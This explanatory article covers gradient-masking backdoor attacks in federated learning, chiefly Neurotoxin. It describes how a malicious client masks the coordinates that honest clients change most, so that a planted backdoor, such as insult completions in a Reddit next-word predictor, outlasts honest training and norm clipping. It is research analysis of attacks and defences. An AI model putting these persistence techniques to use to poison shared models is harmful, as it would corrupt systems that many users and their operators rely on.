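# Gradient-masking backdoor attacks in federated learning and how long they last

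## Why do backdoors in federated learning fade when the attacker leaves?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the clients that hold it, which may be phones, hospitals or other institutions. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph makes good training data but much of it is too private to upload.

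The server has no access to the data or the training, so a client can send back anything. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden response that the model gives only when the input contains a particular pattern, phrase or condition, called the trigger. Most such backdoors fade after the attacker leaves, because the honest clients go on training. Gradient-masking attacks try to slow the fading. A gradient is a list with one entry for each number in the model, showing in which direction and how strongly training should adjust that number. The attacker sets chosen entries to zero, so that the backdoor changes only the numbers whose entries remain. "Gradient masking" has an unrelated meaning in research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a finished model), where *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses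 it for defences that leave an attacker without a useful gradient to follow.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model. Each selected client makes one or more passes over its own data, adjusting its copy by gradient descent, and returns its update, which is the difference between its trained copy and the model it received. The server then averages the updates and adds the average to the model. This averaging rule is FedAvg:

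$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{n}\,(w_i - w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of selected clients, $w_i$ is client $i$'s copy after local training, $n_i$ is the number of examples client $i$ holds, and $n$ is the selected clients' total number of examples. A model is a list of numbers, often millions of them, and the formula applies to each coordinate in the list separately.

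McMahan and colleagues weight clients by dataset size, but many security experiments give all $K$ selected clients the same weight, $1/K$. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks and defences, uses equal weights because a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence.

With ten equally weighted clients, the server applies only a tenth of one attacker's update. Suppose a coordinate stands at 0.50 and the backdoor needs it at 0.90. The attacker submits +0.40, and the server adds 0.04. If the nine honest updates cancel out, the coordinate ends at 0.54. If each honest client instead submits −0.05, together they subtract 0.045, and the coordinate ends at 0.495, below where it started. Larger rounds dilute the attacker further. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019)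 puts a realistic phone system at ten million clients or more, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 in each round.

### Kinds of backdoor

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first federated backdoors. In one example, an image classifier labels green cars as birds and other cars correctly. In another, a next-word predictor completes a sentence about pasta from a certain neighbourhood with an adjective the attacker chose. An ordinary user can set off these backdoors by photographing a green car or typing the start of that sentence, so nobody has to tamper with the input. Other backdoors use an artificial trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, which the attacker has to add to the image when the model is in use.

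Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Main accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker wants both to be high, because low main accuracy attracts attention.

Backdoors last much longer when they target inputs that honest clients rarely hold. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind, called the edge-case backdoor. It defines a $p$-edge-case set as a set of labelled examples in which every input has probability at most $p$ under the data distribution, for some small $p$ above zero. In its image example, photographs of Southwest Airlines planes are labelled "truck". The attacked model learns from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, which includes aeroplanes but none in Southwest's colours. A base-case backdoor targets common inputs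 instead. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) builds one by taking 512 images from one ordinary class and giving them the label of another. This kind is harder to plant and keep because honest clients hold plenty of similar images with the correct label.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker completely controls a few clients, such as phones infected with malware. The attacker chooses their training data and training procedure, can alter the finished weights before submitting them, and can change its methods from one round to the next. It does not control the honest clients or how the server combines updates.

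Later studies keep this setup but vary how many devices the attacker controls and how many rounds it can poison. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than 1% of the devices and takes part in a limited number of rounds, which they call AttackNum. Their smallest value is 40, because the ordinary attack needed that many rounds to reach 100% backdoor accuracy on all their triggers. In their longest runs, 40 of about 22,000 updates are poisoned, or roughly 0.2%. Dao and colleagues allow considerably more poisoning. Their attacker controls 10% of the clients, and during an attack window of 300 rounds, every malicious client that the server selects submits a poisoned update.

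In practice, the attacker can't control when the server picks its clients. But many experiments use a fixed schedule, in which one malicious client takes part at regular intervals, because this makes the effect of each attack easier to see. Sun and colleagues compared a fixed schedule with random selection and found similar behaviour, though the attacker did slightly better under the fixed schedule.

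The server may be unable to inspect individual updates. Because updates can reveal private data, they may be hidden with a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation. In the simplest version described by Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, each pair of clients agrees on random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each submission looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the submissions together, revealing only their sum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this also protects the attacker, since the server can neither notice an odd update nor trace it to its sender. The same limitation appears in *CQSA* (2026), which proposes a quantum version of the protocol. In the experiments of Dao and colleagues, however, the server sees each update unmasked,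 which gives defenders more information.

### Getting past the average

In the baseline attack, a malicious client trains normally on a mix of correct and poisoned examples and submits the result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this hardly works in federated learning. Averaging cancels most of the client's contribution, and the rest soon fades from the shared model. The attacker must be selected often to make even slow progress.

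Their answer was model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges its update enough to undo the averaging. Let $X$ be the backdoored model that it wants everyone to have. With $K$ equally weighted clients, it submits

$$K\,(X - w_t)$$

and the server's division by $K$ leaves $X - w_t$. Added to $w_t$, this gives $X$, provided that the honest updates roughly cancel. In the earlier example the attacker would submit +4.0 where it wants +0.40, and the coordinate would land on 0.90. The method works best late in training, when the model has nearly converged and honest clients no longer pull it strongly in a common direction. The attacker needs an idea of the right factor, though Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that smaller ones also gave high backdoor accuracy. The server in their experiments scales updates by a different constant from the plain average, and the full factor there was 100.

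A single malicious client in one round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy. The baseline attack failed to introduce the backdoor at all under the same conditions. When the attacker could take part in more than one round, controlling 1% of the clients on the image task worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

An update a hundred times its natural size is conspicuous, however, and there is a simple remedy. Norm clipping shrinks any update whose length exceeds a bound $M$ and leaves its direction alone:

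$$\Delta_i \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_i}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta_i \rVert / M\right)}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is client $i$'s update and $\lVert \Delta_i \rVert$ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. An update of length 100 under a bound of 1 keeps a hundredth of its size. Sun and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with an attacker present in every round who knew the bound and kept within it. Most honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 largely stopped the attack, with almost no loss of main accuracy. A looser bound of 5 did not, but adding a little random noise as well helped, a combination known as weak differential privacy because the noise is too small for a formal privacy guarantee. Clipping is harder to combine with secure aggregation, because the server cannot measure an update that it cannot see. Sun and colleagues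 suggest cryptographic proofs that each hidden update respects the bound, and they regarded an efficient version as an open research problem.

Wang and colleagues got past clipping, and every other defence they tried, with an attacker that used edge-case data and repeatedly pulled its local model back to within a permitted distance of the shared one during training. Even an attacker who appeared rarely could build up the backdoor, given enough rounds. In later research, the attacker therefore typically adds a little in each of many rounds instead of replacing the model all at once, and each addition has to survive the honest training that follows.

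### Why honest training removes the backdoor

A backdoor that survives averaging can still fade after the attacker leaves, because no remaining client trains on triggered inputs with the attacker's label. In every round, training on honest data repairs damage to the main task but not to the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compare this with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose one task when it later trains on another.

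Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simple case. Suppose the attacker's model differs from the shared model in a single weight, which the attacker has raised to a positive value, and the attack succeeds in round $t$. From round $t+1$ onwards, only honest clients take part. If the best model for the honest data also uses that weight, any of their updates may lower it and erase the backdoor, so the backdoor's chance of surviving falls with each round. For example, if each round carried an independent 6% risk of erasure, the backdoor would have about an even chance of lasting 11 rounds, since $0.94^{11} \approx 0.51$.

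A backdoor could remain indefinitely if it is stored in coordinates that honest training does not use, because honest clients have no reason to change them. Neurotoxin, the attack that Zhang and colleagues propose, is designed to exploit this by avoiding the coordinates that honest clients change most.

This argument is an intuition, not a proof. Real backdoors spread over many weights and usually decay gradually. Still, it suggests that backdoors fade faster where honest clients' updates are more likely to change the same weights, and several experiments are consistent with this.

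In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the edge-case examples with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest clients' share of these examples grew, although it remained fairly strong when they held half. Sun and colleagues likewise note that honest clients with correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits can repair the attacked model. In both cases the honest clients' data trains the model directly against the backdoor rather than disturbing it by accident, so the results are weaker evidence about backdoors whose triggers no honest client sees. Bagdasaryan and colleagues provide a suggestive comparison for that case, because only their attacker held the backdoor images. A backdoor on cars in front of striped walls outperformed one on green cars. They suspect this is because green cars lie closer to the honest clients' data,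 but they did not test that explanation separately.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is planted. In word-prediction experiments, backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly, while those planted as the model approached convergence tended to last a long time. Early in training, all clients teach the model the same common patterns, and their combined update is large enough to overwrite the backdoor. Later, their updates reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and mostly cancel out.

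The word-prediction model is the closest real example of the one-weight argument. About 94% of its weights are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own data. The weights that represent a rare trigger phrase are therefore mostly ones that few honest clients change. After the attack, backdoor accuracy did not drop suddenly on this model as it did on the image model, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the difference to the embeddings. The comparison supports this explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways that could also have contributed.

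On the image model, backdoor accuracy fell after the attack and then rose again with no attacker present. The one-weight picture does not explain this well, because in it an overwritten backdoor is gone for good. In a full network, many combinations of weights can produce the same response, and honest training can occasionally lead back to one of them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker had trained with small steps and found a backdoored model close to the current one, surrounded by models without the backdoor. Honest clients, taking larger steps, first moved away from that point and later settled in a region where the backdoor worked again.

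### Lifespan, and when it matters

To compare attacks, Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves during which backdoor accuracy stays above a set threshold, which they put at 50%. In their leading example, a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts with norm clipping as a defense, the baseline backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. Researchers differ over how best to measure lifespan.

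Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a lower standard, counting an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy is high for even one round. They compare the backdoor to a software vulnerability, which is dangerous until someone patches it. This standard is reasonable where people use the model while it is still learning, and they stress that clients keep updating federated models throughout deployment. Zhang and colleagues consider a model that continues training for some time after the attack and is released only afterwards, so the backdoor has to last from the attacker's final round until release. If the operator trained the model for another hundred rounds before release, or retrained it on trusted devices as a precaution, the 11-round backdoor would have stopped working long before the model reached users.

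## How does masking the gradient protect a backdoor from being overwritten?

Neurotoxin adds one step to ordinary poisoned training. The attacker finds the coordinates that changed most in the last round and masks them, to avoid the ones that honest clients change most. The poisoned data and the rest of the local training stay the same, so Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a one-line addition to existing attacks.

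### The algorithm

Besides the global model $w_t$, a malicious client in round $t$ needs the aggregated update from the round before,

$$u = w_t - w_{t-1}$$

which it can download or calculate by subtracting one global model from the next. It needs no other client's individual update, so secure aggregation does not get in its way. The attacker uses $u$ as a forecast of what honest clients will change next.

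It ranks the coordinates by the size of their entries in $u$, ignoring the signs, and puts the largest $k\%$ into a set $S$. This gives a mask with one entry per coordinate:

$$m_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \in S \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Local training starts from $v_0 = w_t$. At each step $s$ the client takes a batch $B_s$ of poisoned data, computes the gradient of the loss $L$, sets the entries in $S$ to zero, and only then adjusts its copy:

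$$v_{s+1} = v_s - \eta \, \big( m \odot \nabla L(v_s; B_s) \big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. After the last step, $E$, the client submits $v_E - w_t$. No step changed the coordinates in $S$, so the submitted update is exactly zero there. If the client takes part again, it computes a new $u$ and a new mask.

The client masks the gradient at every training step. From the second step on, it computes each gradient on a model in which only the permitted coordinates have changed, so training can compensate for the coordinates it can't change. If the client trained freely and deleted the forbidden entries at the end, the remaining entries would be part of a solution that relied on the deleted ones. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) attack models that detect crimes in surveillance video. They mask only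 the finished update, then multiply what remains by 1.5.

The Neurotoxin paper uses $k$ in two conflicting ways. It calls the top $k\%$ of coordinates the constraint set, but then describes the projection as one onto the bottom $k\%$. With $k = 5$, an attacker who avoids the top 5% can use 95% of the coordinates, but one confined to the bottom 5% can use only 5%. The experiments treat $k = 0$ as the baseline attack, so $k$ must be the masked share there, because an attacker allowed to use 0% of the coordinates could do nothing. Yet according to one sentence in the results, lifespan improves as $k$ falls until the attacker's task becomes too hard, which fits only if $k$ is the share the attacker can use. Kaur and colleagues define $k$ in this second way. Their attacker uses the 5% to 25% of coordinates that change least, which masks the other 75% to 95%.

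### Why avoiding a few coordinates could be enough

Zhang and colleagues got their best results when they masked between 1% and 5% of the gradient's coordinates. Avoiding so few coordinates can only help if honest training concentrates its changes there, so their method relies on the premise that a very small number of coordinates account for most of the aggregated honest gradient's length.

The premise comes from research on sparse gradients, which tries to reduce network traffic by sending only the largest entries. One of the sources they cite, Ivkin, Ullah and colleagues (2019), in *Communication-efficient Distributed SGD with Sketching*, calls coordinate $j$ of a gradient $g$ a heavy hitter if

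$$g_j^2 > \varepsilon \, \lVert g \rVert^2$$

for some chosen fraction $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, fewer than ten coordinates can qualify, however large the model. Ivkin and colleagues trained networks, including translation models with 73 million and 90 million parameters, by applying only the largest entries at each step. They cut communication by up to 40 times without losing accuracy. This is indirect support for the premise, since training would probably suffer if the large entries did not carry most of the signal. But the machines did not throw the small entries away. Each one stored its unsent entries and added them to its next gradient, a step that Ivkin and colleagues consider important in both theory and practice. Small gradients therefore still changed the model, only later.

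More direct measurements come from language models. Lan, Wu and colleagues (*ZenFlow*, 2025) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters and found that the top 1% of gradient entries made up about 90% of the gradient norm. If the entries were normally distributed, the top 1% would hold only about 8% of the squared norm. Song, Li and colleagues (*Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models*, 2023) put the top 1%'s share at 99% in one layer of a pre-trained model. The concentration was less extreme when they trained the same network from scratch.

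So the premise rests on observation, and how strongly it holds depends on the model and its stage of training. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. For gradients whose $d$ entries have a bell-shaped distribution, *Understanding Top-k Sparsification in Distributed Deep Learning* (2019) derives that the entries outside the largest $k$ hold at most $(1 - k/d)^2$ of the squared length. This guarantees only that the largest 1% of entries hold at least about 2% of the squared length.

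### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a model has ten coordinates and the last aggregated update was

$$u = (0.90,\ -0.05,\ 0.02,\ -0.60,\ 0.01,\ 0.03,\ -0.02,\ 0.04,\ 0.01,\ -0.03)$$

The squared entries add up to 1.1769, of which coordinates 1 and 4 contribute 1.17, or 99.4%. With a masked share of 20%, the attacker avoids exactly those two. Suppose its poisoned gradient is

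$$(0.5,\ 0.3,\ -0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ 0.2,\ -0.1,\ 0,\ 0.1)$$

Masking turns this into

$$(0,\ 0.3,\ -0.2,\ 0,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ 0.2,\ -0.1,\ 0,\ 0.1)$$

and the squared length drops from 0.61 to 0.20, about a third of what it was. This is the price of masking. A small step lowers the loss on the poisoned data by roughly $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient that the client actually uses, so the masked attacker makes about a third as much progress per step. Norm clipping makes the comparison less harsh. If both attackers submit updates of the same permitted length, the masked one makes $\sqrt{0.20/0.61}$, or 57%, as much progress.

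Masking removes a large part of the poisoned gradient here because that gradient is also large in coordinates 1 and 4. If it had been close to zero there, masking would have removed little and had almost no benefit, because the unmasked attack would already have avoided those coordinates. Masking therefore helps the attacker most when the backdoor and the honest task compete for the same weights. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found the largest difference between masked and unmasked attacks for triggers made of common words.

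### What slower erosion is worth

In return, the attacker hopes that honest training will wear the backdoor away more slowly. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, give a way to calculate this. They define $\delta_t$ as the difference between the model as it is in round $t$ and the model as it would have been without the attack, and they estimate how $\delta_t$ changes in rounds with only honest clients. For a single coordinate and one local training step, their formula reduces to

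$$\delta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\, \delta_t$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the honest clients' loss along that coordinate, meaning how quickly their gradient changes as the coordinate moves. If $\eta h$ is 0.10, the shift loses 10% per round and halves in about 7 rounds. If $\eta h$ is 0.01, it loses 1% per round and takes about 69 rounds to halve. If $h$ is zero, the shift stays for good.

In a full network, the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, replaces $h$, and the shift persists if multiplying it by the honest clients' Hessians gives zero. In experiments on small pictures of clothing, Sun, Li and colleagues found that this product was close to zero when attacks were effective. Their attackers tried to make the model mislabel chosen images and did not use Neurotoxin's mask, so an attack can shift the model in directions where this product is near zero even without masking. Masking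 is meant to put more of the backdoor in those directions.

The halving times describe the shift in the weights, and backdoor accuracy may not fall at the same rate. A model outputs the attacker's label as long as that label scores highest, so accuracy can stay near 100% while the shift shrinks and then fall quickly.

### The curvature evidence

Zhang and colleagues support their explanation by measuring the curvature of the backdoor loss, which is the model's loss on the poisoned data. If $H$ is the Hessian of that loss and the model sits at a minimum of it, a small change $\delta$ in the weights raises the loss by about

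$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The top eigenvalue of $H$ is the curvature in the steepest direction, so it limits the damage that a change of a given length can do. The trace is the sum of the curvatures along all coordinates and determines the average damage from a change in a random direction. When both are low, the backdoor can withstand larger changes.

On CIFAR-10, with a base-case backdoor and a masked share of 5%, masking lowered the top eigenvalue from 899 to 210 and the trace from 2331 to 668. A disturbance along the steepest direction would therefore raise the baseline attack's backdoor loss about four times as much as the masked attack's. In the same comparison, masking increased the backdoor's lifespan from 116 to 405 rounds, although the paper elsewhere reports 279 rounds for the masked attack on this task.

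This correlation between flatness and lifespan does not establish that masking works as intended. A backdoor could last because honest training moves its weights less, or because it keeps working when its weights move. Neurotoxin is designed to reduce this movement, but the curvature of the backdoor loss measures how well the backdoor tolerates it. In the formula from Sun, Li and colleagues, the speed of erosion depends on the curvature of the honest loss, which Zhang and colleagues did not report. A direct test would track how far honest clients move the attacker's coordinates after the attacker leaves, and compare Neurotoxin with an attack that masks the same number of coordinates at random.

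The paper's other curvature comparison also suggests that flatness alone does not determine lifespan. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets that the model classifies as positive or negative, masking cut the trace by a factor of 3.6, from 0.097 to 0.027, almost the same proportion as on CIFAR-10. But lifespan rose by only half on Sentiment140, from 278 to 416 rounds, while it more than tripled on CIFAR-10. The tasks, models and accuracy thresholds differ, so the increases were unlikely to match exactly, but the gap is large.

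An experiment with random noise comes closer to testing the intended mechanism. If a masked backdoor sits in coordinates that honest clients rarely change, adding the same noise to every coordinate should hurt it proportionally more than the baseline, whose coordinates already change a lot. Zhang and colleagues found that noise cut the masked backdoor's lifespan by 41%, from 70 rounds to 41, and the baseline's by 24%, from 17 rounds to 13. This fits their explanation, but the result comes from one set of triggers, and the baseline lost only four rounds.

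### Does one round predict the next hundred?

The attacker bases each mask on a single round, but the backdoor has to last for many rounds. After the attacker leaves, it can no longer move the backdoor out of coordinates that honest clients have started to use.

The closest support from federated learning comes from a method for reducing how much data clients send. In *Time-Correlated Sparsification for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning*, Ozfatura, Ozfatura and Gündüz (2021) had ten clients train an image classifier on CIFAR-10. In each round, each client sent only the entries of its update that had been among the largest 1% in the last global update, plus another 0.1% that it chose afresh. The model reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for ordinary training with all the data in one place, so the last update was evidently a good guide to which parameters to update next.

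The last update may not predict unrestricted honest training equally well. In this method, a coordinate outside the top 1% could enter the next update only through the extra 0.1%, so the same coordinates recur partly by design. Ozfatura and colleagues added the extra share because the important coordinates change over time. All ten clients also had similar data and took part in every round. In the Reddit experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the server chose ten of 8,000 clients each round, so consecutive rounds had almost no clients in common. *Leveraging Spatial and Temporal Correlations in Sparsified Mean Estimation* (2021) points out that a node's updates tend to be similar from one round to the next, but this helps little in predicting the next update when different clients train each time.

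Studies of ordinary training suggest that the pattern is fairly stable, at least broadly. Lan and colleagues found that more than 90% of the top 1% of input channels stayed in the top 1% from one step to the next. But a channel is a whole column of weights, and the attacker needs to predict individual weights. *Near-Optimal Sparse Allreduce for Distributed Deep Learning* (2022) calculates the cut-off for a "large" gradient entry and still uses it more than 25 steps later. That works if the distribution of sizes changes slowly, even if the large entries move to different coordinates. None of these studies tracks individual coordinates through hundreds of federated rounds with changing clients, which is what Neurotoxin's forecast depends on.

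The forecast also includes part of the attacker's own earlier updates. In most of the Neurotoxin experiments, one malicious client takes part in every round of the attack window, so $u$ contains about a tenth of its previous submission. A coordinate that the backdoor has changed strongly enough could therefore enter the top $k\%$, and the attacker would then avoid it even though honest clients had barely changed it. The published algorithm does not correct for this.

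### Quiet coordinates are not always safe

Even a perfect record of past updates cannot fully identify the coordinates where a backdoor would last. Suppose the honest loss along one coordinate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} h\, (w - w^*)^2$$

where $w^*$ is the best value for the honest clients. Their gradient is $h(w - w^*)$, which is zero at $w = w^*$ whatever the value of $h$. A coordinate at the bottom of a steep valley therefore looks just as quiet as one on a plain. Once the attacker shifts it by $\delta$, the honest gradient becomes $h\delta$, and a large $h$ means that honest training quickly pulls it back. *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (2022) notes that honest gradients are small where the loss is flat and that this helps an attacker. The reverse does not follow, because gradients can also be small where the loss is steep but training has finished its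 work.

The problem should be greatest late in training, when many coordinates have settled near their best values. A longer attack may partly correct for it. If honest clients' updates strongly counteract the backdoor in one coordinate, that change appears in the next $u$, and the coordinate may enter the mask. This fails if the change is too small to rank in the top few per cent, or if the attacker has already left.

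A coordinate can also be quiet only relative to others. In the worked example, coordinate 2 moved by 0.05 while coordinate 1 moved by 0.90. If coordinate 2 kept moving 0.05 per round in the same direction, it would move 1.0 in twenty rounds, enough to cancel a substantial shift.

A measure of how strongly each coordinate affects the model's output might identify durable locations better than a single update does. One candidate is the Fisher information, the average squared change in the log-probability of the model's own answers as a coordinate moves. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, prove that for several common training methods

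$$|g_j| \le c \sqrt{F_j}$$

where $g_j$ is the expected gradient at coordinate $j$, $F_j$ is its Fisher information, and $c$ depends on the training method and its data. A coordinate with low Fisher information therefore has a small expected gradient, provided that $c$ is not too large. Because the calculation uses ordinary inputs, such a coordinate could still have a strong effect on triggered ones, which would suit an attacker well.

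The bound covers only one training step, and a shift in the weights can change $F_j$ itself. It was a useful but far from complete predictor of which coordinates had the largest gradients. In a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, the top 1% of coordinates by Fisher information included 47% of the top 1% by gradient, compared with 1% for a random choice. The experiment did not involve federated learning or backdoors.

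### Room to learn

The attacker must also be able to build the backdoor in the remaining coordinates. Since many combinations of weights can produce the same response, losing 1% to 5% of the coordinates need not prevent this. But Zhang and colleagues report that the masked attack needs more rounds than the baseline to reach 100% backdoor accuracy, as expected when each step makes less progress.

Masking the heavy hitters provides nearly all the protection, and masking more coordinates after them mainly leaves the attacker less room to learn the backdoor. In the worked example, the next coordinate to mask would be number 2. Masking it would avoid only another 0.2% of the honest update's squared length, but it would remove 45% of the poisoned gradient's remaining squared length.

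The experiments on Reddit posts show the same trade-off. With the attacker present for 80 rounds, the backdoor for one set of triggers lasted 78 rounds without masking, 187 with a masked share of 3%, 22 with 15%, and one with 35%. The backdoors for the other two sets also lasted longest at small masked shares (1% and 5%), and all three did worse at 35% and above than without masking. When the masked share is too large, the attacker still protects its coordinates from honest training but cannot write a strong enough backdoor into them.

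In an experiment with ordinary training on mathematics, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng allowed only the 0.1% of coordinates with the highest Fisher information to change, and the model still made 85% of the improvement that full training achieved. Random sets of the same size did much worse. The coordinates that training uses most are evidently the most efficient ones for learning the main task, and a masked attacker gives up coordinates of this kind. However, Neurotoxin lets the attacker change far more than 0.1% of coordinates, and a backdoor may be easier to learn than mathematics.

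The attack by Kaur and colleagues worked even with much larger masked shares, but their attacker had a stronger position. It controlled one of only four clients, and that client took part in every round and held 38% of the training data. When it attacked intermittently under FedAvg, backdoor accuracy peaked at 57% on average. Accuracy was then above 25% for 382 rounds when the attacker used 5% of the coordinates, and for 293 rounds when it used 25%. This could mean that a stricter mask protects the backdoor better, although the pattern disappeared when the attacker poisoned continuously. Every configuration used a mask, so the experiment cannot show whether masking made the backdoor last longer than an ordinary attack would have.

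## How much longer did the first masked backdoors last?

In the 2022 experiments that introduced Neurotoxin, Zhang and colleagues ran masked and unmasked attacks on ten tasks and concluded that masking can double how long a backdoor lasts. The gain ranged from about sixfold for one set of triggers to almost nothing on some tasks.

### The experiments

Four of the ten tasks use text and six use images. In the text tasks, models predict the next word in Reddit posts or classify tweets and film reviews as positive or negative. The image tasks use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Each simulation has between 1,000 and 8,000 clients, and the server normally picks ten per round. During the attack, the attacker controls one of those ten.

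The server clips updates in every run, using the tightest bound that does not harm ordinary training. A backdoor's lifespan normally ends when its accuracy drops below 50%. Zhang and colleagues raised that threshold to 75% for the tweets and reviews, because a model with two labels can score 50% by guessing. Their table of tweet lifespans, however, uses 60%.

Most of the detailed tests use a next-word predictor built on an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The attacker wants the predictor to complete certain sentence openings with an insult. The three sets of openings are about people of particular nationalities, people of particular skin colours, and roads in particular places. The nationality and skin-colour openings use words that are common on Reddit, while some of the road openings are rare enough to count as edge cases.

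### Longer attacks

The table gives the LSTM lifespans in rounds, unmasked and then masked, with a masked share of 5%.

| Triggers | 40 rounds poisoned | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 11 / 67 | 18 / 110 | 44 / 197 | 55 / 235 |
| Skin colour | 17 / 70 | 25 / 105 | 78 / 123 | 108 / 173 |
| Roads | 18 / 54 | 63 / 147 | 124 / 235 | 159 / 173 |

After 40 poisoned rounds, the masked backdoors lasted three to six times as long as the unmasked ones. The masked nationality backdoor also faded more gradually. Its accuracy stayed above zero for more than 170 rounds, compared with 24 without the mask.

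After 100 poisoned rounds, masking still made the nationality backdoor last four times as long, but it added only 60% to the skin-colour backdoor's lifespan and 9% to the road backdoor's. The masked road backdoor lasted longer after 80 poisoned rounds than after 100. More poisoning should not weaken a backdoor, and the paper gives a single number for each setting, so chance may explain part of this. Masking's advantage shrank with more poisoning for all three sets of triggers, so that trend is more reliable than any single number.

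Masking's relative advantage shrinks in longer attacks because the unmasked attack gains more from the extra rounds. Between 40 and 100 poisoned rounds, unmasked lifespans grew five- to ninefold, while masked ones grew about 2.5- to 3.5-fold. Backdoor accuracy had already reached 100% after 40 unmasked rounds, but further poisoning can still make the model more confident in the attacker's answer, which honest training then takes longer to reverse. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), which proposes a different persistent attack, likewise suggests that spreading the poison over more rounds makes a model less likely to forget the backdoor. *SDBA* (2024) treats repeated injection and masking as two conditions for durability, and a long unmasked attack meets the first.

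Honest training may also concentrate an unmasked backdoor in the coordinates a mask would select. In the one-coordinate formula from Sun, Li and colleagues, honest clients remove a fixed fraction of the attacker's shift each round. Suppose an unmasked attacker adds one unit per round to each of two coordinates, and honest clients remove 10% per round from one and 1% from the other. After 40 rounds, the shifts are about 10 and 33 units. After 100 rounds, they are about 10 and 63. As the attack continues, a larger share of the backdoor ends up where honest clients remove little, so a mask would help less. This is only a possible explanation, since Zhang and colleagues did not track where the unmasked backdoor settled.

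They expected masking to help less in short attacks, because the masked backdoor takes longer to learn. In the nationality results, masking added 56 rounds to the backdoor's lifespan after the shortest attack and 180 after the longest, as expected. But relative to the unmasked lifespan, masking helped most in the shorter attacks.

### The masked share

How large a mask the attacker could afford differed between the three sets of triggers. After 80 poisoned rounds, Zhang and colleagues measured these lifespans:

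| Masked share | Nationality | Skin colour | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (unmasked) | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 3% | 122 | 187 | 292 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 25% | 49 | 4 | 24 |
| 35% | 40 | 1 | 11 |
| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

Every masked share from 1% to 5% made the backdoors last at least 50% longer. At 15%, the skin-colour and road backdoors did not last as long as their unmasked versions, while the nationality backdoor still lasted three times as long. The attacker therefore has some room for error when masking a small share, but how much depends on the trigger.

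The best share to mask was 5% for the nationality triggers, 3% for skin colour and 1% for roads. Without masking, the nationality backdoors had the shortest lifespans and the road backdoors the longest. Backdoors that honest training erodes quickly may benefit from a larger mask, although three sets of triggers are too few to establish this.

The 5% share in the attack-length tests was therefore best only for the nationality triggers. With 80 poisoned rounds, a share of 1% instead of 5% would have extended the road backdoor's lifespan from 235 rounds to 302. A poorly chosen share might explain part of the narrowing in longer attacks. Zhang and colleagues expect that an attacker could find a good share by simulating training on one device with ordinary data, but they do not show that this would find the right one.

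### Shorter triggers

The skin-colour backdoor normally activates after three words, but Zhang and colleagues also built versions that activate after two words or one. In the one-word version, the user types only the word for a colour, and the model suggests the rest of the insulting sentence one word at a time as the user accepts each suggestion. This version is harder to sustain because the colour word appears in many ordinary posts that train the model to continue it differently.

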